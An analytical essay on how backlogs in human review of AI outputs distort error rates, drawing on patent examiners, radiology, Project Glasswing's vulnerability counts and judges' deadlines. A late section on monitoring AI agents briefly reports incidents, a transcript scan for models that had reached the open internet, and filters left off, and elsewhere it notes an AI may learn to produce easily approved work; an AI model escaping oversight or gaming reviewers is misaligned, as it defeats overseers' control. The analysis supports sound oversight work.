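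With the costs used earlier, $800 for an error and $40 for a review, a two-point lead in accuracy over the AI saves only $16 per case, less than the review costs. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people were less accurate than the AI overall but 10.8 points more accurate on the sentences where it was least confident. At the same costs, that lead would save about $86 per case, more than twice the cost of a review. The better argument for deferral is that people only need to be more accurate than the AI where it is unsure.

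The lead can also disappear, as it would have in the clinical audits if the clinicians had been ten points less accurate than planned.

### Less time for each case

Reviewers who could judge a case correctly may not have enough time to do so. Some of the best evidence comes from US patent examiners. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012 to follow examiners through their careers. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time allowed by roughly 10% to 15%, so examiners who rise from grade 7 to grade 14 end up with about half as long. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't get easier ones.

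As their time halved, examiners granted 10 to 19 percentage points more of their applications. They also searched less for earlier inventions, judging by the share of citations they added themselves. Rejections for obviousness made up a smaller share of their objections. Such rejections take especially long because the examiner often has to combine several earlier inventions to show that the new one was an obvious step.

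The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. About 44% of the patents that US examiners granted at grade 7 also won approval from both foreign offices, and the share was 7 percentage points lower at grade 14. If the promotions added 19 points to the grant rate and left the other grants unchanged, only about 12% of the added patents would have won approval from both offices. This figure is rough, and the assumptions can't be exactly right, because the lower estimate of 10 points would imply a negative percentage.

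Senior examiners also have less supervision, which could explain some of the change. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, before examiners gained formal authority to sign off on decisions, and tended to fall again the longer an examiner stayed in a grade. If supervision explained this pattern, supervisors would have had to relax just after each promotion and then gradually become stricter, which seems less likely than examiners adjusting to a shorter time limit.

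Naito generalises this finding to the review of AI outputs and argues that reviewers who are short of time become more lenient. Whether they do probably depends on which decision takes less work. A US examiner has to grant a patent unless they can state a reason to reject it, so running out of time favours approval. Many AI review tools probably have the same bias, since reviewers can approve an output with a click but have to explain a rejection. If reviewers had to reject any output they couldn't vouch for, time pressure would probably make them reject too many instead.

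Suppose the overloaded team decides to clear everything each day by spending half an hour on each hard case instead of an hour. An hour of checking finds half of the errors, and the chance of finding a remaining error is the same in every minute, so half an hour finds 29%:

| | One hour each | Half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases reviewed per day | 10 | 20 |
| Errors in those cases | 2 | 4 |
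| Errors found | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Errors approved | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Error rate among approved hard cases | 11% | 15% |
| Coverage of all outputs | 90% | 100% |

The backlog stops growing and the team finds slightly more errors, but it also approves almost three times as many errors as before. An organisation that uses outputs while they await review is slightly better off, but one that holds outputs until someone approves them releases 1.8 more errors a day.

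### Deciding when to stop

Reviewers without a fixed limit have to decide when they have checked enough. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, model someone who can keep testing each customer while others wait. The best policy is to continue while the probability of a given diagnosis lies within a certain range and to stop once it falls outside. The range should narrow as the queue grows.

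Suppose an output is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each independent check gives the correct answer 80% of the time. One check that finds no fault raises the probability that the output is right to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. A reviewer who keeps checking while that probability is between 10% and 90% stops once one answer has two more results in its favor than the other. This takes 2.9 checks on average and leads to a wrong decision 6% of the time. If a long queue leads the reviewer to narrow that range to 25% to 75%, the reviewer stops after one check and is wrong 20% of the time. The error rate more than triples even though the reviewer is as able as before, because accepting more mistakes is a rational response to the long queue.

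The model also predicts that the range should be narrower when cases are initially more ambiguous, because such cases take more tests to resolve and each test delays everyone waiting behind them. This is a problem for deferral, since even an ideal reviewer facing a queue of ambiguous cases should settle for less certainty on each.

Reviewers can even be right to approve an output just after a check has pointed to a fault. If 90% of outputs are fine, one bad result from an 80% accurate check still leaves a 69% chance that the output is fine. That may be high enough to justify approval when enough people are waiting.

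People don't follow this policy very well. Kremer and de Véricourt (2022), in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, tested it in a laboratory and found that participants adjusted too little to the queue. They stopped too early when few cases were waiting and too late when many were, so they were less accurate than the best policy and kept people waiting longer. Telling reviewers how long to spend on a case at each level of congestion might therefore improve both accuracy and delay without new hires. But a manager who cares mostly about delay may set those times too short, as the patent office seems to have done.

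### When the easy cases are gone

Removing easy cases also changes how often reviewers come across an error. Naito notes that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed only 12%. Because the images were the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap. However, the later session was a test with no patients waiting for results, which may account for some of it.

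This favours sending people a concentrated queue of likely errors. However, part of the improvement comes from people being more willing to say that something is wrong, which also produces false alarms. *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found this kind of shift in laboratory searches.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgments, shows how it works. Suppose each output gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Among correct outputs, suspicion follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among wrong ones, the mean is *d*, so a larger *d* means that the reviewer can tell them apart more easily. If a fraction *p* of outputs are wrong and missing an error costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, the reviewer should reject an output when suspicion exceeds

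*d*/2 + (1/*d*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(*kp*)]

A higher error rate lowers this threshold. With *d* = 2 and *k* = 5, a reviewer who sees all of the AI's outputs, 5.6% of which are wrong, should reject 65% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. In a queue of only hard cases, 20% of which are wrong, the reviewer should reject 87% of the wrong outputs and 19% of the correct ones, despite being no better at telling them apart.

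Correct and incorrect outputs may also be harder to tell apart in hard cases. If *d* falls from 2 to 1, the reviewer should still catch 77% of the errors, but will wrongly reject 39% of the correct outputs. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would think reviewers were doing quite well on the hard cases, when they caught many of the errors only because they rejected a lot of outputs.

### AI triage in breast screening

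A large Swedish trial tested a version of this in practice (Hernström et al., 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*). Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the second group, an AI system scored each mammogram's risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

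Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group. False positives occurred in 1.5% and 1.4% of women, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support. So directing more human attention to the riskier cases can save a lot of work without making detection worse, at least in a task where experts have years of training and later tests usually show whether they were right.

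The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the changed mix, because radiologists also saw the AI's risk scores and its marks on suspicious areas. A person still read every mammogram, so the trial supports giving low-risk cases less attention but can't show what would happen if nobody looked at them.

### Practice and rest

A changed mix of cases may also affect reviewers over months and years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the skills needed to oversee it. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. A developer who approves an agent's code all day may write too little code to notice a subtle mistake. If the AI learns from approvals the developer gives too readily,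 it may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

This position paper reports no measurements of its own. It draws on earlier research about automation, people's reports of losing focus, and studies of AI use in other tasks. One of those studies found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that doesn't show that reviewers miss more errors. The paper includes the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't establish how large the loss of skill is.

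Their argument also seems to apply more to a queue of routine approvals than to one of hard cases, where reviewers have to think all the time. Some evidence suggests that difficult work builds skill. KC and colleagues thought that emergency doctors who favoured easy patients were slower partly because they learned less. Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners with nine or more years at grade 14 had a grant rate over 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade, and raised more obviousness objections. They suggest that examiners whose time limit stays the same learn to find better grounds for rejection.

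New reviewers, however, may need easy cases to learn what a good output looks like. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who start out with AI will never acquire the basic skills of the job, and recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. A team would need these more if deferral took away the easy cases that give reviewers a rest, but nobody seems to have measured how much rest those cases provide in an AI review queue.

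A team can look for signs of decline in its own records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with the AI less over time, and whether their reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. These signs are harder to interpret if the mix of cases is also changing. In the batch of 1,000, the error rate rises from 5.6% among all outputs to 12.7% in the day-three backlog, so reviewers who judged equally well throughout would have a rejection rate more than twice as high in the backlog. If their rejection rate stayed flat, a manager might think they were being consistent when they were missing a larger share of the errors.

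## What counts of completed reviews can support

The statement "We reviewed 95% of outputs within a day" can be accurate but give little information about how many errors got through. A reader who treats it as evidence of safety has to assume that the other 5% resemble the rest, that reviewers checked as thoroughly as they used to, and that their verdicts were right.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, and reviewers check 9,500 of them and find errors in 285, or 3%. Someone who makes all three assumptions would expect 3% of the other 500 outputs to be wrong, so 15 errors would have got through. In general, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is

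(1 − *c*)*u* + *cr*(1 − *g*)

where *c* is coverage, *u* is the error rate among unreviewed outputs, *r* is the true error rate among reviewed ones, and *g* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If 4% of the reviewed outputs were really wrong and reviewers caught three-quarters of those errors, they would still have found 285, but they would have approved another 95. If 20% of the unreviewed outputs were wrong, that would add 100 more. The total is 195 errors, 13 times what the reader expected.

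Suppose the team meets its one-day target in a busy month by halving the time it spends on each output. If every minute of checking is equally likely to find a remaining error, the catch rate falls from 75% to 50%, and 290 errors get through. Coverage is still 95%, and the published error rate improves from 3% to 2%.

A completed review can also involve hardly any checking. *Nudges for Judges* (Petkun, 2021) mentions a California judge who granted a 1,056-page motion, apparently without reading it all, and was reversed on appeal. In software, the reviewer may be another AI agent.

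The meaning of "outputs" also needs checking. If the AI produced 50,000 outputs and the 10,000 are only those that a deferral system sent to people, coverage is 19%.

The count of errors found in completed reviews gives a minimum. If reviewers correctly identified 285 errors, the AI made at least 285, whatever the unreviewed outputs contain. This can help show that the AI makes a lot of mistakes. Arguing that the AI is safe requires a maximum, which completed reviews can't provide without further assumptions.

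### Project Glasswing

The clearest public example comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partner organisations and also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. People then had to check whether the reported flaws were real.

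Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reported 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the second percentage to all 6,202 and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

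That projection assumes the 4,450 unassessed findings are like the assessed ones. Without that assumption, the worst-case bounds described earlier put the total between 1,094 and 5,544.

If Anthropic had chosen the 1,752 findings at random, the projection would be accurate to within about 120. But it doesn't seem to have published the order in which the firms assessed them. It says it prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws when it reports to maintainers, the people who look after each project. The firms didn't sample evenly across severity ratings, since high and critical ratings made up 27% of the findings in May but roughly nine-tenths of those people had reviewed. Within those ratings, the firms might have started with the flaws that looked worst or were easiest to reproduce, in which case the projection is probably too high. If only 40% of the remaining findings were serious, for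 example, the total would be about 2,900.

The projection also leaves out serious flaws that the model rated too low. In a later comparison of 404 findings that Claude had rated medium, the security firms rated 35 as high or critical.

Assessing a random sample of 200 of the 4,450 leftover findings would have resolved most of this uncertainty by estimating the total to within about 300. This would have added little work, since the firms had already assessed nearly nine times that many findings.

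These counts still support the more modest claim that the model found many serious flaws. Unless the firms made many mistakes or counted the same flaw many times, it had found at least about 1,100 by May.

### What the later figures show

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the whole process, and comparing two of its snapshots shows how coverage can improve while the backlog grows:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
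|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Share reviewed | 8% | 17% |
| Not reviewed by a firm | 21,119 | 31,590 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share reviewed doubled, but the number without a firm's review rose by half. Over those 164 days, Claude models added about 91 possible flaws a day and the firms reviewed about 27. At that pace, they would need about three years to finish the November backlog even if no new findings arrived. (Some of those findings went straight to maintainers who had asked for them unchecked, so the firms may never need to review them.)

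The confirmation rate is fairly good evidence that the easy-to-confirm findings weren't all at the front of the queue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August and confirmed 4,576. Between May and August they confirmed 91.7% of what they reviewed, slightly more than before. If they had been leaving the doubtful findings for last, the rate would probably have started to fall. However, the rate isn't evidence about the findings they hadn't yet reviewed, because new findings kept arriving and the two groups may differ.

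The higher rate in November, 94.2%, is not evidence that the newer findings were better. Since August, reviewed findings had increased by 1,368 but confirmed findings had increased by 1,433. New reviews can't produce more confirmations than there were reviews, so either some earlier findings changed status or Anthropic removed some rejected ones from the totals.

"Confirmed" also has a broad meaning here. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate to include duplicates and flaws that a project's maintainers are unlikely to fix. By November the public ledger, which lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, marked 1,654 of its 7,349 entries as duplicates. Some of these duplicates never went through a security firm, so subtracting all 1,654 from the 6,009 would not give the number of distinct flaws.

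The dashboard's comparison of severity ratings shows selection even more clearly. It covers the 1,868 findings on the ledger that the firms had reviewed. Claude rated 1,430 of these as high or critical, and the firms agreed that 1,373 of them (96%) were. In May the corresponding figure was 62.4%, or 69% if we count only the flaws that turned out to be real. Claude's ratings may have improved, but the figure probably rose mainly because the ledger includes only findings that Anthropic has decided to report. Findings that the firms rejected never appear, and those they downgraded have a lower priority for reporting.

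The later figures neither confirm nor refute the projection of 3,900. By November, the firms had rated 1,411 findings on the ledger as high or critical, whatever rating Claude had given them. That raises the known minimum a little, but the count includes flaws found after May and leaves out any that Anthropic wasn't yet planning to report. A direct test would be to follow the 4,450 findings that nobody had assessed by 22 May and publish how many turned out to be serious.

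### Where faster production gets stuck

Glasswing has a queue at every stage. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers. Security firms had independently checked 1,862 of these first, and the other 3,225 went to maintainers directly. About 4,100 findings that the firms had confirmed, including duplicates, had not yet gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

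Maintainers then have to write the fixes. In its May update, Anthropic said that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time. It also said that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported by then, so the average left out the slowest cases.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its claims. Anthropic says it withholds the details because attackers could use them before users install a fix. It also pointed out in May that most reports were still recent and that it had probably missed some patches. Both explanations are reasonable, but the unpatched flaws are still a risk.

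By November, recency could no longer explain all of it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the policy's 90-day deadline without public disclosure. Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents, concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck in ordinary software development too, partly because each change by GitHub's Copilot already takes several human reviews. In popular projects, AI-written changes had security weaknesses no more often than human ones, and they needed no more follow-up work per line. So a team's review queue can grow even when its AI is about as reliable as its developers, because the AI produces more than they can read. The study also found larger differences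 between agents than between agents and people, which is a reason for a team to count its backlog separately for each agent.

### The US judges' six-month list

Publishing a figure can also change how people work, as it has for US federal judges since the early 1990s. Twice a year, the courts list each judge's motions that have been undecided for more than six months and cases that are more than three years old. Judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so the only penalty for a backlog is embarrassment.

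*The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman, 2020) used records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a hand-coded sample of motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. It found that judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before each six-month list. The average motion took 10 to 30 days less, but some took longer.

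Thomas (2018), reviewing an earlier draft in Jotwell's *Take Down the List*, explains how the deadline causes the delays. To stay off the list, a judge had about seven months to decide a motion filed on 29 August 2011, but about 13 months for one filed two days later. Once a motion had missed one list, the judge had little reason to decide it until just before the next. About a fifth of the motions that missed the March list were still undecided three weeks before the September one.

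A one-day target for reviewing AI outputs would create a worse version of this incentive, because an output that has missed the target can no longer count toward it. The overloaded team can review only ten of each day's 20 hard outputs. If it reviews the hard ones in order of arrival, they soon all wait more than a day, and the team reports that it reviewed 80% of outputs on time. If it reviews only hard outputs that arrived that day, it reports 90%. The team does the same number of reviews either way, but in the second case it never reviews the hard outputs it missed.

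In the draft that Thomas reviewed, appeals courts were 40% more likely to send back cases closed in list weeks, which suggests that judges make more mistakes under the deadline. But adverse selection could explain some of the difference. Judges have often put off the cases they finish just before a deadline, so those cases may be harder than average, and appeals courts might send more of them back even if the judges took plenty of time.

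Petkun's research avoids most of this problem by comparing motions by how much pressure their filing dates created, which has little to do with their difficulty. In a 2021 draft covering nearly 500,000 motions, the effects on quality were mixed and depended on the method. The published version, in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (Petkun 2026), is more definite. Judges resolved the motions under the most pressure about 14% faster, but later delays offset part of the gain, and appeals courts reversed these decisions more often. Across all motions, the list reduced the time taken by about 4%. Law Street Media's *The Two Days of the Year* found that motions decided in the last month before a list had a similar pattern of outcomes to those decided at other times. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Petkun's result, because judges could grant the same share of motions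 and still get more of them wrong.

Publishing the backlog doesn't by itself prevent this kind of distortion, since the six-month list already counts overdue work rather than completed work. The distortion comes from the list's single cutoff. In a draft, De Figueiredo and colleagues suggested publishing average or median durations instead. A review team would have to include undecided outputs in those figures, or it could improve its average by leaving the slow ones undecided.

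### A statement about monitoring AI agents

AI companies now make claims about how much of their own systems' activity they monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written after incidents in outside organisations' test environments, says the company expanded its offline monitoring to cover "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", meaning its staff's use of its most advanced models as agents.

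This implies that the monitoring covers more than it did before, but it doesn't give the share of the agents' activity that is monitored. If staff used agents in ten ways and Anthropic monitored nine, the monitoring would cover most forms of use, but the tenth could still account for more than half of what the agents did. "Offline" normally means that a monitor checks records afterwards, so it can help people find and respond to a problem but can't prevent the first instance. We also can't tell from "cover" how often the monitor detects misconduct or how many of its warnings a person reads. If people have to judge those warnings, the warnings form another review queue, and the hard ones may wait there too.

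A coverage share can include only the channels a company has thought of. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, hadn't considered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic later raised its estimate of what the risk had been in February from very low to low, and said it now thought other unknown gaps were more likely. It also thought this gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

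A large number of completed reviews doesn't show how many cases were missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. The number of transcripts shows how much work the search took. The number of missed cases depends on how often the scan recognises a case and on which activity produced no transcript. If the scan recognises only half of such cases, finding four suggests there were about eight. The article also credits Anthropic with being unusually specific and publishing its definitions, which makes it easier for outsiders to ask about missed cases.

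Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents. The first question is about what the denominator was, and any coverage figure should come with the answer.

### Limiting intake

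One response is that an organisation shouldn't have outputs it can't review. It could limit the AI's production instead of trying to work out what is in the backlog, keeping the number of outputs multiplied by the average review time within the reviewers' hours.

The overloaded team needs 28 hours a day to review its 100 daily outputs and has 18, so it could accept at most 64 of them if the mix of easy and hard ones stayed the same. In practice it would have to accept fewer, because outputs arrive at uneven times. Under the waiting-time formula given earlier, with one person reviewing at a time in order of arrival, the average wait more than doubles from 3.3 working hours at 58 outputs a day to 7.1 at 61. At 64, it would keep growing. A manager who sets intake by average workload alone will therefore probably set it too high.

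Anthropic limits the reports it sends in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it paces submissions to what maintainers can handle and tries to agree on a sustainable rate with a project before sending it many findings. Its scanning service sends findings that nobody has reviewed, but only to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports.

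But these limits protect the maintainers, not the security firms' queue. Anthropic kept searching after May, and its backlog grew. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

The case that Anthropic should have stopped looking for security flaws seems weak. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has found it, and Anthropic says that different AI models increasingly find the same ones. Refusing to search would keep the queue short but leave the software just as vulnerable. The case for an intake limit is much stronger when the AI output itself creates the risk. If an agent never writes a code change, that change can't introduce a bug, and the organisation loses only the benefit of the change.

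### Blocking by default

An intake limit needs a rule for what happens when the queue is full. Under blocking by default, nobody can use an output until a reviewer has approved it, and the AI must stop producing more when the queue reaches a set size. An organisation that does this can truthfully say that every output in use has been reviewed, although how much that means depends on how careful the reviews were.

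Anthropic, for example, reports that it restarted most of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, after building a new monitor for it. Some high-risk training environments stayed paused until people could review them.

The drawback of limiting intake is that most blocked outputs are correct. If the overloaded team accepts only 64 outputs a day, regardless of type, it turns away 36, of which about 34 are correct and two are wrong. If it accepts all the easy outputs and turns away ten hard ones, it loses only eight correct outputs and still keeps out two errors. So the limit should be set in hours of review rather than number of outputs, and it works better if the team can predict which outputs will be slow to review.

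Whether to block hard outputs depends on what an error costs. At the earlier figure of $800 per error, releasing a hard output unread costs $160 on average, because one in five is wrong. Blocking it loses the value of a correct output four times out of five, so blocking is cheaper if a correct hard output is worth less than $200. That will often be true of a minor code improvement, but perhaps not of a hospital test result that a doctor needs today.

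Some work shouldn't wait for a place in the queue. Anthropic's pacing rule exempts flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and Anthropic aims for a fix to those within seven days. But each exemption weakens the rule's guarantee, and an organisation under pressure may keep adding exemptions.

Blocking also increases the pressure on reviewers, because the people waiting can see who is holding them up. The patent examiners described earlier granted more applications when they had less time for each, and reviewers facing a stopped production line might do the same. A team that blocks by default would need to keep using planted errors to measure its catch rate. Otherwise it could avoid a backlog by approving outputs that nobody has checked properly. The selection may also shift to the people who assign the AI its work, who may stop requesting hard-to-review outputs if those use up the daily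 limit. The AI's measured error rate will then fall because it is doing easier work.

### What a useful report would contain

A report on a review queue should describe the unfinished work as well as the finished work. Suppose the overloaded team always takes the newest hard outputs first, and outputs expire after ten days. Its figures after 30 days would look like this, assuming reviewers catch every error they look at:

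| | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Received | 3,000 |
| Reviewed within a day | 2,700 (90%) |
| Found to be wrong | 108 (4.0% of those reviewed) |
| Still waiting | 100, all hard, evenly spread in age up to ten days |
| Expired without review | 200, all hard |
| Wrong in a random audit of 50 unreviewed outputs | 10 |

A manager who saw only the first three rows would think the queue was in good shape. The backlog might not change that impression, because it stays at 100 from the tenth day, when outputs start to expire as fast as new ones pile up. The count of expired outputs shows that the team is falling further behind. If the system approves outputs when they expire, about 40 errors have already gone through.

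The audit also provides an estimate of the error rate among unreviewed outputs. Ten of the 50 audited outputs were wrong, so about 60 of the 300 unreviewed outputs are probably wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 90. Sixty would be more than half as many errors as the team found in its 2,700 reviews. The audit takes 50 hours that the team would otherwise spend on new hard outputs, so the share reviewed within a day would fall from 90% to about 88%. That drop seems small, but a manager judged on the one-day figure would have a reason not to run the audit.

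An output's age in the queue is useful only with a reason for the delay. Federal judges can give a reason for each delay, such as "complexity of case", according to Colorado Politics (2023). Colorado Politics' *Federal judges' backlog holds steady on Colorado's district court* (2025) describes a motion from December 2022 that a judge still hadn't decided in September 2024 because a related order was on appeal. A reviewer could record whether an old output is waiting for an expert, for missing information, or for anyone to open it. These delays need different remedies, and only the last is clearly due to a lack of attention.

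Anthropic's dashboard already counts the findings at each stage, defines its terms and lets readers filter by severity. The most valuable additions would be the age of the unreviewed findings and the results of reviewing a random sample of them.

Outsiders could also check such a report using the ledger's method. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. If Anthropic later changed the finding, the hash would no longer match, and it says it never removes a hash. If an organisation published a hash for every output when it entered the queue, outsiders could choose the audit sample themselves and would notice if the organisation left out an awkward case.
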